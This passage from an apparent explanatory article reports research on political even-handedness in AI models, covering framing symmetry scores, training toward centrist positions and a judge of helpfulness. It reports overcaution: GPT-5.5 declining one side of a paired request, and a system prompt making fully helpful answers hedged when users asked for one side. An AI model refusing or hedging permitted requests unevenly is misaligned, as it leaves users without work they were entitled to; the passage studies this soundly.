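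The table also shows that models with high even-handedness scores can still frame opposing requests differently. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude all passed at least 90 percent of Anthropic's pairs but scored about 40 percent for symmetrical framing. In one example, when asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed harms that it attributed to the religion and its institutions. It declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead attributed harms to particular laws, governments and movements.

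The scores do not measure whether the trained model's arguments were true. A response halfway between two slanted examples may be inaccurate if the evidence favours one side, and the researchers' list of manipulative techniques includes false balance. They also warn that if the examples lean one way, the model will learn to treat that lean as neutral. Training also moved the model's own policy preferences towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Republicans have positive values. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily a position most people would agree on.

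They also found that adding Anthropic's system prompt to Opus 4.7 raised sentiment consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 percent and lowered helpfulness from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, as many fully helpful answers became partly helpful. Whether this is a loss of quality depends on whether the reader wants caveats. The helpfulness judge marks answers down for hedging when the user asked for one side of an argument, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to mention other perspectives on contested questions. Those perspectives might help a voter trying to decide but distract a student preparing for a debate.
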